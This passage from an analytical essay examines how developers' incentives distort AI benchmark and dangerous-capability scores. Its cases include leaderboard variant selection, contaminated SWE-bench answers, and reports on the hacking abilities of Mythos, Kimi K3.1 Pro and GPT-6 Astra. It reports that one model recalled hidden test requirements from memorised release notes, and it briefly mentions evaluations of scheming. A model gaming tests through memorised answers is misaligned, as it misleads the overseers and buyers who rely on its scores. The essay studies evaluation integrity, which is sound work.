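| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten variants. A gain of 22 points reflects only a small difference in quality, since it means winning about 53% of contests against an equal model. But it can move a model up several places in the ranking. The identical model's two scores were only 17 points apart, and four other models stood between them.

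Arena disputed much of the paper. It correctly pointed out that the intervals around the two identical models' scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But this does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. A summary box in their paper gives about 100 points from only ten variants, which is hard to reconcile with the 50-point result, and Arena specifically disputed the 100-point figure.

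The two sides seem to have measured different things. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is more than double the voting noise in the experiment with identical models, so the simulation probably includes real differences between variants. Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which luck alone could plausibly produce once each model has thousands of votes.

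Arena welcomes developers choosing a variant that is actually better, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This is reasonable if customers want what Arena's voters want. In another test by Singh and colleagues, two versions of one model scored 1059 and 1097 on Arena, with nine other models between them, though each version was slightly better than the other on some other benchmarks. Choosing the higher-scoring version would please Arena's voters, but it would serve a customer worse if their work resembled the benchmarks on which the other version did better.

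New votes only gradually reduce the error that luck adds to a score, so the error is largest on launch day, when the model is being publicized. If Arena pools old and new votes, a score that was 22 points too high after 2,000 votes will still be about 11 points too high after another 2,000, and about 2 points too high after another 18,000.

### Llama 4 and what Arena changed

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 model Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, but users who tried it found it worse than models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. New votes could not have solved this, the main problem with Llama 4, because they would only have made the entered version's score more precise.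 *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Arena denied giving large developers special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It still promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. It also promised to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes after the model's release.

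Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. These changes would largely stop developers from choosing which scores to publish, but they would also create a conflict between a developer's aims of improving its model and advertising good scores. Engineers use private trials to learn which version people prefer before release, and a company that must publish every failed trial will run fewer of them.

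Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and enters its models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to visitors less often than rival models. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the researchers' interpretation, though Arena did not dispute the number of variants Meta had tested.

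### Training close to the test

Private testing can also supply training material. Every contest gives the developer a real user's prompt, so a company collects more prompts if it has more models on Arena or if its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. A single OpenAI or Google model could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for a Reka model. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

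To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained versions of one model with different proportions of it. Increasing Arena data from zero to 70% of the training mix raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that the result does not carry over to the live leaderboard because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The size of the gain may well differ on the leaderboard, but models' results there correlate closely with their ArenaHard results. The experiment also shows that training can raise a test score without making the model much better at anything else.

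Developers can get a similar effect without the test questions themselves by training on examples that closely resemble them. *The Benchmark Trap* compares the result to memorisation. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, cite several studies in which models did much worse on altered versions of a popular set of school maths problems than on the originals. But it is hard to say where legitimate training ends. A company whose customers write software should train its models on software problems, and some of these will resemble the benchmark's questions.

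Models can also learn the answers without anyone intending it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this benchmark in August 2024 by choosing 500 problems from an existing set. In each, a model must fix a real fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. Developers routinely reported their scores when launching models until February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped doing so and advised others to stop too.

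OpenAI gave two reasons. Engineers had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests required one particular way of writing the fix, and others checked for features missing from the task description. That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if all the problems outside the audit were sound. A model working only from the descriptions might therefore score no higher than about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

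The other reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task did not mention, and the model's chain of thought shows that it recalled the setting from the software's later release notes.

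Higher scores on SWE-bench Verified had come to partly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Inflated scores are bad for buyers, and they would also mislead OpenAI's own safety staff, because the company tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's evidence is more credible because it implicates the company's own model. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers. The research group Epoch AI now labels the old benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

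### More computation for one's own model

A developer can also give its own model more time, better tools or more attempts than its rivals got. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems, shows the effect of extra attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, or 13%, in each of two runs, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Between them, the two runs solved eight problems, or 17%. If a company published the combined figure next to a rival's 13% from a single run, its model would appear to lead by four percentage points, though the two might be equally good.

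Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's o1. Alejandro Cuadron ran the model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) attributed the difference to OpenAI's test set-up, which he thought could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other systems meaningless. Both judgements can be right, since a set-up that shows the most a model can do is often unsuitable for comparing it with others.

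Independent evaluators can test every model under the same conditions. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI allows every model up to a million tokens per FrontierMath question. In February 2026, the maintainers of SWE-bench reran the benchmark on the current models, using the same agent for each. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the results did not come from the laboratories themselves.

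### Who paid for FrontierMath

A developer can gain a less visible advantage by paying for the benchmark. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. When OpenAI unveiled o3 that December, the model scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

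Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath had not known about OpenAI's funding either. One of Epoch's contractors wrote in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in January 2025.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November, and received it shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch had not told contributors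 that an AI company was paying, although the contract did not prevent it from doing so.

According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Later results do not suggest that it broke the promise. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 hardest problems and their solutions, and Epoch had kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 hidden problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%), the opposite of what cheating would produce. The numbers are small, and they are for a later model than o3.

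Epoch AI's disclosure is much better now. On its page of FrontierMath scores, it states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also publishes a list of its funders and clients, which includes projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. One of the 2026 projects with OpenAI was an audit of FrontierMath's data. In June of that year, Epoch released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors may have mattered more than OpenAI's funding to anyone who had used the old scores to choose a model.

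### Firms that sell both training data and rankings

Some companies sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Scale AI, for example, supplies training data and runs the SEAL leaderboards, which use private questions. Bansal and Maini point out that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale AI while it was ranking their models. A firm in this position has a reason to write tests that suit its clients.

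Bansal and Maini were more interested in a bias that could arise even if everyone was honest. People who write training answers develop a taste for certain kinds of answer, and may prefer models trained to answer that way. To test this, they used two AI models of similar strength, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as stand-ins for the experts at two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, then had both GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 new questions.

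GPT-4o preferred its own student model 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred its own 60.9% of the time. GPT-4o's student model was rated 1003 with GPT-4o as the judge and 959 with Claude, so changing the judge alone lowered its rating by 44 points. Developers have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points.

Human experts may be less consistent in their tastes than AI models, which would make the effect smaller. Bansal and Maini also say they saw no such effect in the actual SEAL rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial interests and that different organisations do the training and the testing. Disclosure would help readers account for the financial conflict, but it would do little about shared taste, because the judges may not know they have it.

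### A simulated market for scores

Dave and colleagues examined how well held-out tests counter training close to the test. Their simulated market has six developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes scores. The responses of customers, investors and the regulator then affect the developers' budgets in the next round. In some runs, language models make the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator, and in others everyone follows fixed rules.

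Each simulated AI model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus some random noise, and the public sees only the highest score so far. A customer's satisfaction is also an average of these abilities, weighted by the customer's needs. The researchers then subtract satisfaction from the published score, counting mainly the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. A positive gap means the published score overstates how satisfied these customers are.

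In the simulation, benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, and the researchers think this is also true in reality. Developers that follow the scores therefore invest in a different mix of abilities than customers need.

When the researchers replaced 13 public benchmarks with held-out versions, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When they used fixed rules instead of language models, the gap narrowed on nine. It widened on the same three benchmarks in all ten language-model runs and in at least 96% of the rule-based runs.

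This happens because the hidden questions in the simulation test a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. In a simplified clinical test, a model with a level of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning scores 0.605 if the public questions depend 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning. It scores 0.65 if the hidden questions depend equally on both. The model is no more useful to doctors, so if the public score already overstated its usefulness, the hidden score overstates it more.

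This result depends on the researchers' assumptions. They chose the weights and did not check whether any real held-out test shifts credit in this way. When they gave the hidden questions the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. Starting the market with a different set of benchmarks stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the rule-based runs. Measuring satisfaction only among the customers who care most about safety changed the direction for four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation also leaves out companies that try models on their own data before buying, and markets where a regulator must approve a product first. Dave and colleagues therefore offer their findings as hypotheses for others to test.

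Keeping the questions in a held-out test secret protects against memorisation, but the evaluator still has to check that they measure the abilities the test is supposed to measure.

The researchers also simulated an evaluator that charges for submissions, sells early access, and lets developers keep the best of up to ten tries. The average gap between score and satisfaction rose by 0.010. They did only two language-model runs of this kind, so the result indicates at most the direction of the effect.

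### The case for competing on scores

Good tests are expensive, and a company that hopes to win on them has a reason to pay for them. OpenAI paid for 300 original maths problems that other evaluators could not easily have afforded, and Epoch AI can use them to test OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI also had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. A developer that did not care how its models compared with others would have less reason to spend this money on public benchmarks, although it would still want private tests for its engineers.

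Competitors also have a reason to expose each other's inflated claims, and they uncovered several of the cases above. Cohere's researchers investigated Arena because they thought it disadvantaged their model. OpenAI looked for memorised answers in Anthropic's and Google's models as well as its own. Outsiders without a product to sell helped too. Cuadron ran o1 himself, and users noticed that Maverick was worse than they expected from its rank. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, became suspicious of Arena when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked first by a wide margin, according to the technology site The Decoder.

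But the correction usually comes after the publicity. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder attracted a lot of attention in its first few days for its impressive scores, before anyone found the flaws in how its developer obtained them. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI stopped using it. Checking a claim is also slow and costly, because many small choices in the test set-up add up, and independent testers often get quite different scores from the developer's.

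Better reporting would make the checks easier. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for anyone who publishes a comparison. They would list the prompts, scoring and settings, explain how uncertainty affects the ranking, and provide a way to correct errors later. A developer could still choose flattering tests, but a rival could repeat the comparison without guessing how the developer ran it, perhaps while customers were still deciding what to buy.

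## Capability scores that help sales and hinder approval

A high score on a hacking test can attract a bank that wants to find flaws in its own software, but it can also alarm an official who fears attacks on banks. The developer would like a high score to win the bank's business and a low one to reassure the official. Biology creates a similar problem, because a model that helps researchers design medicines may also help someone design a weapon.

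A developer cannot easily sell a model's useful skills without its dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a direct result of its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complex code can also find the weak points in it. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity at its launch in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the most dangerous level in its own rules.

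### How effort changes a score

A model's score depends partly on how much effort the developer puts into elicitation, including how many tries it allows. If a model solves a task 15% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. Counting only the best of many tries can make a model look better than it is on a leaderboard, but it is often the more realistic measure of a dangerous skill, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

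Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected several cases in which more effort or a different tester changed the result:

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research skill | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
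| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the model instead of Anthropic |

When Anthropic tested its newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same research tasks, the model scored 0.24. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. There may be a good reason for the difference, but Anthropic did not give one.

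The set-up matters for downloadable models too. Agarwal (2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its developer's service, with reasoning switched on and a content filter running, and on another company's computers, with neither. The results differed so much that Agarwal considered single summary scores too unstable to base policy on.

A developer has more reason to investigate low scores on some tests than on others. If its model does badly on a benchmark that customers read, engineers will look for a fault, such as a missing tool or an answer in the wrong format. A low score on a dangerous-capability test makes the model easier to launch, so people in a hurry have little reason to look for similar faults. The company can therefore understate the danger without intending to.

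In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) similarly warn that companies may make their safety evaluations too easy to pass. But they also point to an incentive in the other direction, since preparing a model for such a test often means making it better at the task, and the engineers may learn how to improve the product. This benefit is probably larger for hacking tests, which resemble the software work that customers pay for, than for tests on weapons.

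### The 2025 critique of company reports

Stein-Perlman's main complaint, in June 2025, was that companies published high scores and declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In four published biology tests, its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation. OpenAI did not say what result would have shown that o3 was capable of giving novices that help.

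Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological skills, but its public evidence was six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 fell below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but mostly did not say which tests had led to that conclusion. For tests on three practice networks for hacking, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

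These examples are better evidence of poor explanations than of dangerous models. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest its models were safe. Meta's model also turned out not to have dangerous hacking skills, even though Meta's tests had badly underestimated it. Stein-Perlman called the elicitation examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic check.

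Readers of the post disagreed about how much it mattered. One defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests rarely require long memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be little help with a real project. That is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's decision on o3. But the same reader could not see why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. Another reader claimed to have found unknown flaws in real software using Sonnet 4, which would mean the official tests had missed a useful skill. Stein-Perlman doubted that the results had much effect on what companies released.

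*Audit Cards* (2025) also reports that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports with a reporting standard called STREAM. It says that publishing results can build public trust and let outsiders examine the methods. A report that gives scores without methods may build that trust, which helps the developer's reputation, but it leaves outsiders unable to check how the scores were produced.

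Some reports from 2026 are clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to assess each danger level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests counted. Anthropic's 2025 report mostly did not show this. But Stein-Perlman asked companies to name the tests and also to say what result would have changed their minds.

A report's length is a poor guide to its quality. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) skipped many parts of OpenAI's card, describing them as necessary "in case something goes wrong" but unsurprising.

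The companies' claims about hacking have also become easier to support. In 2025 the companies mostly tried to show that a model could not do something, and failed attempts show this only if the tester tried hard enough. OpenAI now says that its best models can carry out dangerous attacks, and a single working attack is good evidence for that. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical danger. This is one level below "Critical", so OpenAI still has to show that there are things the models cannot do in these areas.

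### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of advertising

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it for defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about. The company wanted defenders to have a head start in fixing them. It said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards.

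Critics suspected that the warnings were really advertising. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to create excitement about a product that was not ready, ahead of the company's share offering. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had earlier made a broader charge about safety evaluations. After researchers criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, Sacks called the methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

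Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised the model's ability to find sophisticated vulnerabilities and demonstrate that attackers could exploit them. Anthropic gave these same abilities as its reason for withholding the model.

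Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the card included ordinary selling points, such as a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggested that a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%, so Mythos Preview's score may partly reflect memorisation.

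On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale at twice the price of its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company went from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version. The speed fits the advertising theory, but also Anthropic's account that it was waiting for safeguards. Fable passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, including some from people doing legitimate scientific or security work, and a company interested only in sales would not have wanted to annoy those customers.

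There is good evidence that the danger was real. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used the private version to find and patch flaws in their own software, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). Large companies with early access warned that the model could threaten critical American infrastructure. Even Sacks, who usually dismissed such fears, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

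Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The donations are hard to explain as a way to win customers, but the credits could be one, since software companies often offer free use at first in the hope of selling more later.

So the warning was largely true, and it was also good advertising. Outsiders cannot see how much, if at all, self-interest motivated it, but they can ask whether anyone independent was able to check the claims. Withholding a model makes this harder, because ordinary users can't try it and complain, whereas they could with Meta's Llama 4, and did. In this case the partners could check, and several of them compete with Anthropic.

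The publicity had drawbacks as well. Leicht and Phillips-Robins trace the government's interest in controlling AI models to the alarm over Mythos, which led to the June order that took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. But the publicity also made officials want the technology. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was preparing guidance to let government agencies use the company's new models, about two months after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The guidance would let agencies get around that label. Axios also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities, so Anthropic's lead was brief.

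### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to raise its model's coding score while lowering its hacking score. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot reported that the new model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The company also said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training.

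Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights, the files needed to run and modify it. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, or stop users from removing the safeguards, so it has more reason to limit the model's capabilities before release.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its models getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks for rewards. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to run code of its own choosing on the target.

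A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts. The released model solved 81%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

Extra tries could make up the difference. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the unfiltered version would succeed about 54% of the time on a single try and the released model about 43%. Five tries with the released model would then be more likely to produce a success than three with the unfiltered version. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may be unable to solve some of them in any number of tries, so extra tries probably help less than this.

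The result shows that a developer can partly separate a saleable skill from a dangerous one, but that most of the hacking ability comes with general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights with hacking ability beyond the most advanced already available. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The released model also scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that Moonshot measured at 85.7%, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it.

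Moonshot had its own reasons to be careful. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. American officials at CAISI had also tested the previous model, Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a different test of hacking skill, and they found it stronger than the best open-weight model of June. Moonshot could expect them to test the new model too.

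Moonshot could have removed the material and published only the lower score, or no score. Publishing both made it look responsible and showed how capable a model it could have released. Maier called the comparison rare and worth having, and suggested asking other developers for the same. Outsiders can test the released model once they have the weights, but they cannot repeat the comparison because Moonshot kept the unfiltered version and the test private.

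### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in September, the first time any of its models had received that rating. It had judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below that level in June. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel during expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them.

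The rating delayed the product but did not stop it. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused Astra a month before the launch after the model triggered its safety protocols. According to the Japanese news site ITmedia NEWS (2026), OpenAI then released a version restricted to defensive uses and began giving security defenders access to the more advanced functions in stages through a programme called Daybreak.

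On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for GPT-6 Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company's computer system. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the design and nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

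GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network without human help on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computation. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

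This is useful evidence about whether OpenAI was honest about both models. Experts led OpenAI's tests of Astra, whereas OpenAI reported that Sol did not produce a complete attack on its own. Astra's higher rating could therefore have reflected the experts' help. AISI's test makes this less likely, because it used the same network for all three models and found the same difference. It also gives no sign that OpenAI understated Sol's abilities when it wanted a broad release in June.

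The test is weaker evidence of how the models would perform in attacks on real companies. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. These conditions suit a test of what a model can do at its most dangerous. A customer using the public version would face the safeguards, and a real attacker might also face defenders.

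Even so, the result may have helped OpenAI's sales. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. A security manager who read this might well take it as an endorsement of the model and want to use it to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

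OpenAI's decision to sell a "Critical" model with restrictions also changes which test the company most needs to pass. A developer that claims a model is safe because it lacks a skill needs a low score on the capability test to release it. If the developer instead admits that the model has the skill and relies on safeguards, a high score no longer prevents the sale, and the developer has more reason to test those safeguards less rigorously.

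### When it pays to publish a high danger score

In these three cases, companies published high scores for a dangerous skill, so the prediction that developers understate danger doesn't always hold. But the cases are a biased sample, because when a company successfully hides a danger, there is no high score to discuss. All three also concern hacking ability, which is unusually easy to sell to the people it threatens.

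Suppose a developer gains B in sales and goodwill by publishing its capability scores, and would lose L from a government restriction. The chance of a restriction is q if the developer publishes and s if it doesn't, where s may be above zero because officials may learn of the danger anyway. Publishing is worthwhile if B is greater than (q − s) × L.

Suppose a restriction would cost a developer ten weeks of revenue, and the chance of one is 30% if the developer publishes its capability scores and 10% if it doesn't. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds two weeks' revenue. If government testers would probably find the danger themselves, the chance of a restriction without publication might rise to 25%, and a benefit of more than half a week's revenue would be enough. An institute like AISI can therefore encourage candour even if it has no power to stop a release. These numbers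 are invented, and the calculation leaves out any extra penalty a company might face if officials caught it hiding something.

A developer can benefit more from a high hacking score if it sells the model only to trusted buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI both found customers who saw a high score as a reason to buy, and could withhold the full version from everyone else. This approach was less useful to Moonshot because it was about to release its weights publicly, which may help explain why it reduced its model's hacking ability instead.

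Goodwill is harder to measure. Moonshot earned some praise for its candour, but none of the three cases shows that candour alone brings in much money. It would probably bring in less if every company were candid, since a developer gets more credit for openness when its rivals are secretive.

A restriction on a rival can make a company more or less willing to report dangerous capabilities in its own model. OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 in June even though it had rated the model below "Critical". If officials are likely to restrict every leading model anyway, a company gains less by staying silent. By September, officials had seen restricted launches from both companies, so a "Critical" rating may have caused less alarm than it would have in the spring. But if officials restrict only the company that raised the alarm, its rivals have a reason to make their own models look harmless so they can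 win its customers.

Developers are most tempted to keep quiet about dangerous biological skills. Drug companies may pay for a model that is good at biology, but selling it to them does little to protect everyone else. Software makers can patch a flaw within weeks, but vaccines, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take much longer, so a government that learned of the danger might also keep the model off the market for longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that after what happened with Mythos, executives who found such a skill in their next model "might think twice" about telling the government unless the law required them to.

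## Evaluation as evidence of responsibility

A developer that publishes unflattering results hopes to earn trust. Customers who struggle to judge a model's quality also struggle to judge its safeguards. A hospital that lets a model work on patient records will suffer if the model leaks them, so it may pay more or sign sooner if it believes the developer is careful.

A careless company can call itself responsible as easily as a careful one can, but it will have more trouble passing a demanding test, particularly one run by an outsider.

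### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which a company must describe its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes it better evidence than a launch announcement. The possibility of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, so the warnings are not forecasts. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages describe events that could harm the company's "reputation and brand", business or finances, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

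*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning that any safety controversy, real or perceived, "could prove significantly damaging to our business", whoever was at fault. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a more specific warning. Anthropic told investors that the dispute over the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

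Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If doubts about the company led customers to spend 5% less for one quarter, it would lose $840 million in revenue.

The contract limits that led to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department probably improved its reputation among people who worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they also gave some business customers a reason to hesitate.

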